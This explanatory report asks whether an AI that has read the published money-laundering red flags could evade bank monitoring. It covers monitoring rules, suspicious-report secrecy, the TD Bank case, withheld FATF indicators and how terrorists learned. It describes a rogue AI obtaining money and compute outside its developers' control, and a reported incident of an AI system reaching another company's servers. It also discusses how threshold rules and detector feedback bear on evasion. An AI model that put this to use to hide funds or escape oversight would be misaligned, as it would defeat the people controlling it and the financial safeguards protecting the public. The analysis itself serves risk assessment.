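# Can an AI that knows the published money-laundering red flags evade financial monitoring?

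## How banks look for suspicious money, and why an informed AI is a concern

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Terrorist financing means providing money to terrorists, whatever its source. Nearly every country requires its banks to watch for both and report their suspicions to the authorities. The common standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose Recommendations countries write into their own law. The Recommendations, published as FATF (2012) and amended up to 2025, include sections on customer checks, wire transfers, the reporting of suspicious transactions and the secrecy of those reports.

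FATF, regulators and police forces also publish descriptions of how criminals move money, to help bank staff recognise the methods. Criminals can read the same documents, but most seem to piece together what banks notice from advice, rumour and failed attempts. An AI system trained on a large share of public text could draw on nearly all of this information at once. The concern is that a *rogue AI*, meaning here an AI system that obtains or moves money outside the control of the people responsible for it, could use this information to avoid showing the warning signs. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on how the monitoring works.

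### One payment, from the account to the investigator

Suppose a small trading company opens a bank account and, some months later, sends a transfer to a supplier abroad.

Before any payment is made, the bank carries out *customer due diligence*, checking who the customer is, who owns the company and what activity to expect from the account. Staff see identity documents, company records and the owner's own description of the business. They cannot see a person who controls the owner but appears in no document, and they can do little to test the description until money starts to move. The description is still useful because much of the bank's later work is comparing payments with it.

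The transfer itself goes through *transaction monitoring*, an automated review that flags customers' payments for staff to examine. The systems vary, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the US Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's (FFIEC) manual for bank examiners. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. At some banks, employees read periodic reports that filter payments on a single condition. Large banks usually run software that covers deposits, withdrawals and transfers of every kind. The software may apply fixed rules or compare each customer's activity with their past activity and with that of similar customers. Most systems in practice are rule-based, according to *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool that generates artificial bank data for testing detection methods.

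Monitoring software uses the amount, the time, the two accounts and the customer's profile. It has no record of what the supplier delivered, and it can't follow the money after it reaches another bank. Östman and colleagues, several of whom work at Swedish banks, list as a basic difficulty that an institution can observe only its own part of the transaction network. Banks also can't observe cash. In their simulation, a launderer's cash is kept in a separate balance hidden from the bank, and the bank may have only a weak signal, which is that the account sits unused while its owner spends money from somewhere else.

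If the transfer meets the conditions of a rule, the system raises an *alert*, which is a case for an analyst to review. Legitimate events can also trigger alerts, and FFIEC gives a house sale, an inheritance and a gift as examples. Cashiers and account managers also refer customers whose behaviour seems odd to them, and a subpoena or another police inquiry can prompt a bank to look at an account that never met any rule. An adversary who had mastered the rules could still come under review in these other ways.

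The analyst can check the payment against the due-diligence file, the account history and whatever an internet search turns up about the supplier, but usually lacks relevant information held by another bank or the police. The law allows for this by not requiring a US bank to establish that a crime took place. The bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction may involve illegal activity, or when the transaction does not fit the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. It must also report transactions designed to evade the reporting laws, so evasion that an analyst recognises is itself reportable. FFIEC calls the decision to report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus more on a bank's process for making it than on individual decisions.

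If the bank suspects something, it files a *suspicious activity report* (called a "suspicious transaction report" in many countries). In the United States, it must file within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than from when the alert appears. If the activity continues, the bank may file again after a 90-day review, within 120 days of the previous report. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other US agencies issued guidance that clarifies these duties without changing the legal requirements.

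The report goes to the country's *financial intelligence unit*, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Under the international standard, reproduced in *Recommendation 29* by CFATF (the Caribbean regional body of the FATF network), the unit receives and analyses the reports, can ask the reporting firms for more, has timely access to financial, administrative and police information, and passes its results on. It is therefore often the first place where one bank's suspicion about the trading company can be connected with another bank's suspicion about the supplier. But the unit depends heavily on what banks choose to send, and if neither bank filed a report, it may have nothing that connects the two companies. The reports it does receive describe suspicions that are often unverified, which Östman and colleagues treat as a problem for training detection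 models on past reports.

Police and prosecutors are responsible for investigation, and they can compel testimony, search premises and seize money. They can find out what the payment was for, which nobody earlier in the chain could do with confidence, but they look closely at only a small part of what reaches them. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites research by Nazzari and Reuter, who conclude that the anti-money-laundering system mainly produces intelligence and does little to prevent laundering.

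### Why the customer never hears about a report

The trading company is not supposed to learn about this process. The FATF standard, as published by CFATF, prohibits financial institutions and their staff from *tipping off*, which means disclosing that they are filing a report. The same Recommendation protects staff who report in good faith, even if they did not know what the crime was or if no crime occurred.

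Under US law, a bank may not reveal whether a report exists. If a litigant subpoenas one, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify the authorities. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can keep watching it.

This secrecy is meant to stop suspects from moving their money and destroying evidence. It also limits what an adversary can learn by withholding *detector feedback*, which is information about how a particular monitoring system responded to particular behaviour. When a transfer goes through without trouble, the sender cannot tell whether it met no rule, raised an alert that an analyst closed, or led to a report that an investigator is now reading. A sudden account closure or a request for documents does reveal something, but the secrecy still makes trial and error a slow and unreliable way to learn, for an AI as much as for a person.

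### From a published red flag to a monitoring rule

A *red flag* is a published warning sign that a customer or transaction may involve money laundering or terrorist financing. A *typology* describes a recurring method of doing either, as investigators reconstructed it afterwards. It is usually published with case examples and the red flags that a bank might notice while the scheme is under way.

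Here is a generic red flag of a common sort: an account receives money from many people who have no evident connection with the customer, and most of it leaves again soon afterwards. Software cannot apply that sentence as it stands. Somebody at the bank has to turn "many", "most" and "soon" into quantities. Let n be the number of different senders over the past d days, and let r be the share of the money received in that period which has already left. A simple rule is then:

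raise an alert if n ≥ N and r ≥ R

The bank picks the period d and the limits N and R. It may also apply one version to all accounts and a more refined one to a group of them, which the FFIEC describes as normal.

The red flag describes senders with no evident connection to the customer, but the rule omits this condition because the bank has no reliable data on who knows whom. A sports club treasurer who collects money for a trip and then pays the hotel will therefore trigger the rule. Östman and colleagues list money flowing from many accounts into one, and from one account out to many, among both the ordinary and the criminal patterns in simulated bank data. An analyst has to check whether the senders have an evident connection to the customer.

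An informed adversary is someone or something that knows the published red flags and typologies and shapes its behaviour accordingly. It can learn from the published sentence which quantities are likely to matter, but not d, N or R, or whether this particular bank has such a rule at all. The FATF standard leaves the design of monitoring systems to the institutions, and the systems differ a great deal. FFIEC expects banks to restrict access to their settings, test them periodically, and check new filters against common laundering techniques. Because the public literature describes those techniques, the more closely a bank follows it, the better a reader can guess what the bank is measuring.

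*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) contrasts the older rules with AI systems that infer patterns from data and do not depend on predefined thresholds or known typologies. A bank using such a system may be looking for patterns that no published red flag describes.

### Hiding a source and hiding a purpose

Laundering hides the criminal origin of money, and textbooks divide it into three stages. In placement, criminal money enters the financial system. In layering, a series of transactions separates it from its origin. In integration, the owner spends or invests it as if it were lawful. A launderer with a large criminal income has to account for wealth that has no lawful source, and many red flags are meant to detect the mismatch between the money and the customer's known circumstances.

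Unlike money laundering, terrorist financing can start with lawful money, such as a salary, a small loan or a donation, and the sender hides what it will be used for. For reporting purposes, the interpretive note in CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 20* defines terrorist financing as the financing of terrorist acts, organisations or individuals, even where there is no link to a specific act. Under the note, banks should report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, whatever the amount. That is sensible when small sums can do great harm, but it does not help a bank identify which small payments are suspicious. Sending part of a wage to a relative may produce the same records as sending it to a fighter. Banks often need outside information to tell the two apart, such as a name on a sanctions list or a tip from an intelligence service.

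Authorities also struggle with terrorist financing. FATF (2025) warned in July 2025 that the risks were evolving and that there were gaps in countries' ability to understand them.

### A rogue AI that needs money

Researchers who study AI systems outside human control are interested in their finances because running an AI costs money. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It names detection and early warning as a challenge. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep running unaided. It lists the ability to obtain money or computing power as one of four capabilities such an agent would need. The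 agent might also use money to buy online services or pay people to work for it.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and 14 expert interviews to examine how outsiders might detect such a system. In one scenario, an AI escapes its developer and pays for computing with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them. The study considers network traffic to the few large providers of AI computing the best lead. It proposes complementing this with financial intelligence on odd billing, purchases of computing power and flows of cryptocurrency.

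Financial monitoring would offer only limited protection. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might use about $75 of computing a day, or roughly $27,000 a year, which is an unremarkable software bill for a small firm. A thousand copies would use roughly $27 million a year, which would be unusual for such a firm. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's payments are hard to tell from ordinary automated ones, and that there is limited literature on what agents can do financially. The AI might also avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as unauthorised resource acquisition. An intrusion of that kind need not involve any payment for a bank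 to review, so financial monitoring can only help when the AI buys things.

For that part, terrorist financing is a closer comparison than money laundering. The AI in the scenario earned its money from real work, so it has no past crime to conceal. It only has to hide who controls the money and what it is for, and its purchases look like everybody else's. Societies already run a large system that tries to detect small, lawful-looking payments with a dangerous purpose, so it is reasonable to ask whether that system would also detect the AI's payments.

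The comparison is imperfect. Sanctions lists name known terrorists, but no such list exists for rogue AIs. However, a rogue AI would have more trouble opening an account, because it has no passport and banks open accounts for people and companies. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms should always know which legal person stands behind an AI agent. A rogue system could meet this requirement only through deception or with a willing human. Officials have so far focused mainly on cases where there is still a human offender to find. The October warning from FATF (2025) was about criminals who exploit generative AI and AI agents.

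One argument for monitoring terrorists' money is that terrorists make mistakes, partly because they do not know what banks look for. An AI that had read the manuals might not make those mistakes. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals for monitoring AI systems "can be gamed" once they are well understood, and bank monitoring has had decades to become well understood.

This argument often confuses three things: what the AI knows, what it can do with that knowledge, and how defenders respond. An AI that can list every FATF red flag may still not know one bank's settings or how that bank responded last week. Avoiding a rule also has an *adaptation cost*, which is the money, time or volume the adversary loses, or the extra exposure it takes on, by changing its behaviour. Reading about red flags doesn't provide an account, an identity or an income. Banks and authorities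 can also change their rules, train models on data the adversary has never seen, compare records with one another and use their own AI systems to work on alerts.

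## What is published about detection, what is kept secret, and what a language model knows

Anyone can read the most general information an adversary might want about detection, but the rest gets harder to obtain the closer it comes to a particular bank's settings.

| Layer | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Typology reports and red-flag lists | Anyone, for the most part | Which of the signs a given bank looks for |
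| Regulators' advisories, examination manuals and evaluations of countries | Anyone | How a given bank meets the regulator's expectations |
| Enforcement records | Anyone, usually years after the events | The bank's exact settings, and whatever it has changed since |
| Restricted indicators and confidential reports | Authorities, and the firms they choose to inform | The settings that each bank chooses for itself |
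| A bank's own thresholds, customer baselines and model scores | Some of its staff and its examiners | What other banks and the police know |

### Typologies and red-flag lists

In *Typologies*, an article in the trade publication *Money Laundering Bulletin*, Cochrane (2023) counts about 43 FATF reports on typologies and trends from 2006 to 2021. Governments, national regulators and FATF's regional bodies publish similar material, and academic journals and compliance training courses cover many of the same topics.

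FATF's red-flag list for virtual assets (cryptocurrencies and similar digital holdings) is a fair example of a published list. One group of indicators concerns the source of a customer's funds and wealth. The handout for FATF's *Virtual Assets Red Flag Indicators of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2020) includes the caution that a single indicator does not necessarily prove a crime. A transaction with several indicators and little or no logical business explanation could point to criminal activity and calls for further examination. A reader of the list therefore learns the signs, but not how many a particular bank will tolerate or which explanations its analysts will accept.

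*Motivating a standardised approach to financial intelligence*, a review of 105 typology reports, identified 16 typologies and 2,565 red-flag indicators. It also found over 200 kinds of people and organisations involved in laundering, and over 200 instruments for holding or moving value. The reporting was often inconsistent, and the reviewers recommend looking across typologies instead of treating each one separately.

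A computer can easily store and search 2,565 indicators, far more than a compliance officer could keep in mind. This is probably the clearest advantage an AI would have over a human reader. But a bank is unlikely to run a separate rule for every indicator, since somebody has to review the alerts each rule produces. The full list therefore shows only what a bank *might* be looking for. An adversary trying to avoid every indicator would have to change far more of its behaviour than any single bank's rules required.

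Another weakness of typologies is that they usually omit methods nobody has detected, because officials compile them largely from cases that investigators uncovered. An AI that avoided every published red flag would mostly be avoiding the mistakes of people who got caught. That could help it, but a bank may also notice signs that did not expose anyone in the past.

Regulators' advisories are often more specific. *Operational alert*, a public document on terrorist financing from Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, names regions that received money suspected of supporting Daesh (Islamic State) and Hizballah, and a line of business that often came up in the Hizballah cases. It also divides an extremist traveller's journey into five phases, from before departure to return or interruption. FINTRAC drew these patterns from financial transactions it had received and analysed, so the alert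 gives readers something close to feedback on what gets detected, though only in aggregate and without showing which firm noticed what.

Other public documents describe weaknesses in the controls. FATF and its partners evaluate how well each country fights illicit finance and publish the results, and FATF also names countries with strategic deficiencies. Examination manuals such as the FFIEC's describe what an examiner expects to find at a bank. A reader can build a good picture of how monitoring is supposed to work from all this.

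### What the TD Bank case revealed

Actual monitoring can be very different, as a US prosecution showed in October 2024. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the bank added no new scenarios to its transaction monitoring from 2014 through 2022, although it knew of deficiencies and was introducing new products. (A scenario is a rule or set of rules aimed at one kind of suspicious behaviour.)

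The bank had also excluded categories of payment from automated monitoring. These included most cheque activity and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, an electronic network for routine American payments such as wages and bills. As a result, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five bank employees assisted one of them.

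FinCEN found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that TD Bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers on anti-money-laundering work. In some annual self-assessments, two of the responsible managers listed keeping the programme's costs flat as an accomplishment. Alerts and investigations piled up from 2016 through 2019. In 2022 the bank had fewer staff on the work than in 2020, although alerts were still rising. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

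Enforcement records like these can also reveal when a bank filed its suspicious activity reports, which the law normally keeps secret. FinCEN describes a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money) that moved more than $300 million through TD Bank from 2018 to 2023. The bank began reporting the activity only after a police inquiry in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of it. In 2024 it filed a report on about 98% of the transactions. According to a statement quoted by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the bank wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions in total.

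This is detector feedback, but it came too late to help an evader much. The public learned of the monitoring gap about six months after it had ended. By then the bank had nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff. It accepted an independent monitor under the settlement and also agreed to a *look-back*, which FinCEN describes as a consultant's review of historical transaction data so that the bank can file the reports it missed. A payment that passed in 2019 could therefore still lead to a report years later. A reader of the record might suspect that other banks have gaps too, but could not tell from it which banks or which payments.

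The case also suggests that knowing the red flags does not necessarily give an adversary an accurate picture of what it faces. An adversary who had studied the public guidance would have expected a bank of this size to monitor most of its payments, and would have spent resources on precautions against monitoring that did not exist for most of the volume. Less careful launderers could benefit from the gap without knowing about it. Knowledge of the bank itself would have helped an adversary most, and employees are a much better source for that than FATF.

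### The indicators FATF withheld

In June 2016, FATF approved a report called *Detecting Terrorist Financing: Relevant Risk Indicators* but kept the indicators from the public. FATF (2016) announced the decision in the published outcomes of its meeting in Busan, South Korea, and said it was made "to preserve the usefulness of these indicators". National authorities would receive the indicators and pass them on to the relevant private firms.

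FATF developed the indicators with considerable input from governments and firms, and described them as an extensive but not exhaustive checklist. The report also explained how to use the indicators and how governments and firms could improve them by sharing contextual information. Without this information, a bank often cannot tell these payments from ordinary ones.

The practice has continued in some form. A later FATF brochure, *Operational Reports on Fighting Terrorist Financing*, marks several reports "Restricted access" and directs interested readers to their national authority. It also describes regular confidential updates on the finances of ISIL (Islamic State). FATF decided to produce these updates in October 2016 and later extended them to Al-Qaeda. The June 2019 update used information from 18 delegations.

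FATF's reason for secrecy is plausible, but its announcement offers no evidence that publication would have made the indicators less useful. FATF also has not applied the same policy everywhere. Its public 2020 list for virtual assets covers terrorist financing as well as laundering, and the Canadian alert is also public. The withheld indicators may overlap a good deal with what officials have published elsewhere, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

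There is also a limit to how secret such a list can be, because banks can use an indicator only if their staff know it. FATF's arrangement therefore means showing the list to firms in many countries. Sharing it more widely makes it more useful but also more likely to leak. Keeping the indicators among governments would have been safer, but the institutions that see the payments could not have looked for them.

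### What stays inside the bank

Information about a single bank's monitoring is usually more useful to an evader than any of this, and the bank has no need to share it widely. It comes in several forms, which are kept secret in somewhat different ways.

Thresholds are the simplest, because they are just numbers that somebody chose, such as the limits N and R in the rule for money that arrives from many senders and soon leaves. An insider could disclose them in a sentence, and they would stay accurate until the bank changed them.

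A *customer baseline* is a record of what is normal for an account, so the bank can apply one rule to everybody and still treat customers differently. Suppose that m is the average amount an account usually receives in a week, s is the usual variation around that average, and x is the amount received this week. A simple rule would be:

raise an alert if (x − m) / s > K

A deposit that is ordinary for a wholesaler can be far outside the normal range for a student. Account holders could estimate m and s from their own payments, but they would not know K or how far back the bank looks. Some software instead calculates m and s from a group of similar customers, whose data the account holder cannot see. Even a complete leak of the bank's rules would not include the values of m and s, which change as customers' behaviour changes.

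A *model score* is even harder to infer from published information. A machine-learning system combines many features of an account into one number, using weights it derived from past data. Somebody who knew every published typology would not know which features the system uses or how heavily it weights them. The bank's own analysts may see a high score without a full explanation, so even an insider willing to help might have little to pass on.

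### The dispute over publishing typologies

Cochrane asked five practitioners whether officials should publish typologies that criminals can read as easily as bank staff can. Most thought criminals learn little new from them, but they had different reasons, and some of these reasons apply to an AI much better than others.

Tristram Hicks, a former detective superintendent at New Scotland Yard, doubts that criminals study typologies. He thinks they adopt the techniques of more experienced people. He adds that the academic literature already gives a good idea of how laundering works and what the police look for, and that television writers have been broadcasting typologies for years. He also offers a small piece of contrary evidence, which is that police found a copy of the United Kingdom's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 in a well-known drug dealer's bedside drawer after it was passed.

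This argument depends on people's habits, so it does not carry over to an AI. Most criminals lack the time or desire to read hundreds of pages of official documents, and they have friends who can tell them what works. An AI system can process the same pages in minutes, and it may have no experienced launderer to ask. If publication has been harmless mainly because few criminals read the documents, it becomes riskier when an adversary can read all of them.

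Ross Delston, an American lawyer and former banking regulator, makes a stronger argument: published typologies are not very helpful because their writers have generalised, redacted and sanitised them to fit more than one case. This limits what any reader can learn from them, however fast or diligent. The redaction is partly to protect bank employees, because, as Delston points out, criminals might retaliate if a typology revealed which institution, department or person was involved. Writers therefore remove clues about who noticed the scheme and where, which an evader would need to understand how it was detected.

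But Delston does not think everything should be public. He regrets the lack of detail because it also hinders the police and the banks. He would like every financial intelligence unit to have a research arm that writes longer typologies for restricted use. He says some methods are so straightforward that criminals and terrorists could change their behaviour to avoid raising red flags if the details came out. He suggests limiting certain typologies to the financial intelligence units, which is stricter than FATF's 2016 arrangement. This would protect the material better but keep it from the banks that run the monitoring.

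Delston's two positions are consistent. He considers the existing public documents fairly safe because they are vague, and he would restrict detailed ones because they would be less safe. On this view, the harm from an AI that has read all the public documents depends heavily on how much detail officials have put in them.

Ursula M'Crystal, a former South African police officer who has worked in financial intelligence units, thinks the answer depends on the country, including how corrupt it is and how robust its institutions are. Police tend to share typologies from sensitive investigations only through trusted contacts. But publication has benefits outside banking. She gives the example of a ring that stole catalytic converters, which are car parts containing precious metals. US authorities broke up the ring in November 2022. Public knowledge of the scheme could influence policy on trade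 in precious metals, and it draws attention to scrapyards, which have no anti-money-laundering duties in many countries.

John Cassara, a former special agent of the US Treasury, thinks secrecy matters much less than enforcement. He cites the Black Market Peso Exchange, a system for laundering drug money that authorities have known about since the early 1970s. Officials have published reports on it, held hearings in Congress and taken countermeasures. The criminals know all this, yet he says "we are powerless to stop it". He makes a similar complaint about *trade-based money laundering*, which uses trade in goods to disguise transfers of illicit value. Chris Mathers, a former undercover officer in Canada, also sees criminals using the same techniques as before, and he would focus on making sure banks know their customers.

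Cassara's examples suggest that launderers and the people trying to catch them are often not limited by a lack of knowledge. Where a method survives even though everyone knows about it, reading about it would give an AI little advantage over human launderers. Reading should help an AI most where monitoring works reasonably well and depends on a few specific signs that the evader could avoid. Those are also the cases in which Delston would keep the details secret.

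All this is testimony from five experienced people, and none of it compares what criminals did before and after a typology came out. Such a comparison would be difficult because investigators are least likely to meet the criminals who adapted successfully.

### How much of this a language model knows

Saying that a language model "knows" the red flags could mean that its training text included them, that it can reproduce them on request, or that it can apply them correctly in a new situation. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

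Developers rarely publish a complete list of the documents they train a model on, so outsiders can usually only infer that a particular FATF report was included. For the public layers this is a good inference, because the documents are free and many sites host copies. FATF's 2016 announcement is also on the website of the Eurasian Group, one of its regional bodies. The brochure on restricted reports is on a Latvian government site, and FinCEN's order against TD Bank is also an exhibit on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's site.

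Restricted texts can also become public for ordinary reasons. Cochrane's article on whether typologies should be public is available only to subscribers on the publisher's website, but the full text has been on a blog since November 2023. A paywall is a much weaker barrier than official secrecy, though. For the 2016 indicators, a model's training text most likely included the report's title, its purpose and the reason for withholding it, but not the indicators themselves. The model could then discuss the list without being able to use it. Individual banks' settings are even less likely to be in the training text, and no single document could contain every customer's baseline.

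A language model does not necessarily recall everything in its training text. Models generally reproduce material that appears in many documents better than material that appears once. A model is therefore most likely to recall the common red flags, which many authorities repeat, and may omit or misstate an unusual indicator from a single regional report. One could test this by asking a model without web access to list the indicators in a particular FATF report, then counting how many it got right, left out and made up.

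A high score on such a test might reflect good guesses rather than memory. Many red flags are close to common sense, and a model that had never seen the list could produce a fair number of them by guessing what would worry a bank. A correct guess is as useful to an evader as a memory, but a red flag that it confidently made up would lead it to guard against something nobody looks for. Recall also matters less if the AI can search the web and read the list.

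Sound application is the most demanding of the three, and success at recall is poor evidence of it. A model may perfectly repeat the red flag about money from many unconnected senders, but to use it for a bank, the model has to judge whether the senders of real payments are unconnected to the customer. Experiments in which language models investigate alerts measure this kind of skill. If the experimenters supply the relevant rules with the case, however, a good result is weak evidence of what the model would have recalled unaided.

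An evader has to predict how a monitoring system it cannot inspect will respond to behaviour it has not yet tried. A fair test would use a simulated bank, give the model all the public documents but none of the bank's monitoring settings, and ask it which accounts would raise an alert. The test would then compare its answers with those of a person who had only a general idea of what banks find suspicious. If the model did no better, its greater knowledge of the documents would be little help in evading monitoring.

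It is therefore reasonable to assume that a capable model can list most of the common published red flags, from memory or by looking them up. It is a much bigger assumption that the model can use them to make accurate predictions about a particular bank. Skill at investigating alerts is only indirect evidence of that ability, because an investigator sees the account history, the due-diligence file and the reason for the alert, while an evader has to guess at most of them.

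## How launderers and terrorists learn what gets noticed

People who launder money or finance terrorism also have to guess how a bank will respond to something they have not tried yet. Most of them guess without having read the manuals, so their record gives some idea of how much an AI would gain from having read all the manuals. Michael Kenney, an American political scientist, has studied how drug traffickers and Islamist militants learn. His research is mainly about smuggling and violence, but it carefully distinguishes between learning from documents and learning from experience.

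### Manuals and experience

Kenney (1999) argues in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State* that Colombian trafficking organisations change their behaviour in response to experience and new information. They store the lessons in routines, procedures and their members' memories, and they keep the innovations that work well enough. He thinks this helps explain why the trade survived after the government dismantled the Medellín and Cali groups. The police learn too, and in *From Pablo to Osama* Kenney describes the contest between the two sides as "competitive adaptation".

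Some of the traffickers' improvement may not come from learning. According to Brookings' *Drugs and drones*, law enforcement has tended to weed out the least competent traffickers and leave the most adaptable groups. That alone would raise the average skill of those who remain.

Traffickers can also buy information. *Corrupt Colombian Government Employee And Criminal Defense Attorney Convicted* (2013), a statement from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, describes an employee of Colombia's Attorney General's Office who took bribes from a defence lawyer to leak confidential documents about American requests to extradite alleged traffickers. A suspect who saw such a document would learn that prosecutors were after him, which he could not have found out by watching his own bank account.

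For *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008), Kenney interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including officials, activists and some current or former militants. He uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge that militants have. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that a manual or an instructor can set out in steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Mētis* is practical knowledge that people gain by doing, and it varies from place to place. Kenney concludes in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that online material spreads a good deal of techne but is not much use for passing on mētis.

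Published red flags are techne, knowledge that can be written down as rules. Knowing what staff at a particular branch would find odd about a certain kind of customer is mētis, practical knowledge that people mostly get by being that kind of customer or by working at the branch.

Kenney found that militants learn, but not particularly well. They mostly make routine changes, such as switching how they communicate or choosing a less protected target. Secrecy between the parts of a conspiracy stops lessons from spreading, and the people who prepare an attack often die in it or go to prison soon afterwards. A shorter article, also called *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), describes how militants need practice to become competent, but practising exposes them to surveillance.

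This dilemma is milder with bank accounts. Anybody can lawfully practise ordinary banking for years, and the risk comes only from practising the suspicious part.

### The 9/11 hijackers' accounts

The 9/11 hijackers knew little about American banking, but this hardly hindered them. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, examines the plot's finances. The three were on the staff of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, and they had access to the account statements and transfer records, the FBI's analyses, and reports of what captured plotters said under interrogation.

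The monograph's appendix, *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, puts the cost of the attacks at $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of this went into the hijackers' American accounts, including roughly $130,000 in transfers from abroad. The hijackers also brought cash and traveller's cheques into the country, and used cards to draw on foreign accounts. They opened their American accounts in their own names with their own passports. They typically made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do.

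The September 11 hijackers were not experts. A teller at a SunTrust bank in Florida spent about an hour explaining to two of the plot's leaders how to wire money. In June 2001 a SunTrust branch refused to cash a cheque for $2,180 because one of the two, Marwan al Shehhi, had shown documents with different addresses and the signature did not seem to match. The manager asked other branches to watch the account for possible fraud. SunTrust did not consider reporting this to the government because it had no evidence of a crime.

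No financial institution filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that, even in hindsight, none should have. In their view, the controls had not failed, because they were not designed to detect transactions of this kind.

If the plotters meant to avoid notice by keeping amounts small, they did not do so consistently. An early news report on Police1, a website for police officers, cited federal investigators who believed the hijackers had deliberately kept many of their first transactions below the size at which banks must report cash. One opening deposit in the staff's records was slightly below that limit. But the largest transfer from Dubai was for $70,000, and Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit whom the FBI arrested before the attacks, declared $35,000 to US Customs when he arrived.

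Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who sent most of the transfers, did try to hide his identity. After one exchange house in Dubai copied his work identification, he switched to another exchange house and mostly gave false names. He still left enough personal information for the FBI to identify him afterwards. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought he relied less on the false names for his security than on the huge volume of ordinary business passing through Dubai.

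Ali said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the plot's leader, was displeased when he heard about the $70,000 transfer because he thought such a large sum would alert the security services. Ali had not been worried, because he worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that computer companies in Dubai often moved that much. He gave this account in custody, so it may be self-serving, but the transfer did go through without trouble. Mohammed was applying a general warning sign that anyone could have read about. Ali's knowledge of what was normal for that trade in Dubai was more useful, and Kenney considers that sort of knowledge hard to get from documents.

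After the attacks, investigators tried to draw warning signs from the case. The FBI noted that the hijackers had come to banks in groups, said they were students, spent heavily on flight schools and airfares, and received transfers from the United Arab Emirates. In the monograph's chapter on banks, *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the staff thought this profile might help catch an identical plot but expected the next plot to look different. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of large banks, worked with government investigators for two years to develop a general financial profile of terrorists and concluded that it could not be done.

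FATF's July 2025 report on terrorist financing, which drew on contributions from more than 80 countries and territories, describes more self-financed cells and a rising threat from lone individuals, who often rely on small amounts of lawful money and petty crime. According to the report, politically motivated terrorism is hard to trace partly because the spending before an attack is small and not very visible. Some of the report's new risk indicators, as summarized in *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing* by CIMA, the Cayman Islands regulator, concern travel to high-risk countries and card use near conflict zones. Because an AI does not travel, it would avoid many of these indicators without having read them.

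### What a customer can learn from a bank's response

When an account holder tries something, the bank may refuse the transaction, ask questions, close the account, or do nothing the account holder can see.

A refusal is the most informative response, because it follows directly from a particular act. Shehhi knew that SunTrust would not cash his cheque and could probably guess that the addresses were the reason, but he could not see the notice that went to the other branches. A bank's questions show what it wants to know, but banks also ask routine questions to keep their files up to date. An account closure comes later and is harder to interpret, because it may reflect months of activity or a commercial decision unrelated to suspicion. Banks do not always act visibly when they are suspicious. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, a bank that has filed a report must monitor the account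 and refuse further transactions it considers suspicious, but it can choose whether to end the relationship.

Silence is the most common outcome and the hardest to learn from, since the law keeps reports secret. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the customer's estimate, before trying something, of the chance that the bank would report it. Let v be the chance that a customer whom the bank has reported notices some sign of trouble, and u the chance that an unreported customer notices a similar sign, such as a routine question. If the customer notices nothing, the estimate should become:

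P(reported | silence) = p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − u)]

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the bank has reported them (p), and 2% of unreported customers see signs of a report anyway (u). If 90% of reported customers saw such signs (v), seeing none would lower the customer's estimate to about 4%. If 10% do, seeing none lowers it only to about 28%, so the customer has taken the full risk of the trial and learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever reported and unreported customers have much the same experience. Delays make seeing no signs even less informative, because a bank may take weeks to report and investigators may take years to act.

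Kenney recounts how Western governments installed metal detectors and X-ray machines at airports in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. Terrorists turned to assassinations and hostage-taking, and some later looked for gaps in the screening. Any passenger can see a metal detector and watch what it stops, but bank customers cannot do the same with monitoring software. People who cannot observe a defence have to act on guesses. One militant testified in London that he and his associates visited pornography and sports websites so that anyone monitoring them would take them less seriously. They could not easily check whether anyone was watching or whether the tactic had worked.

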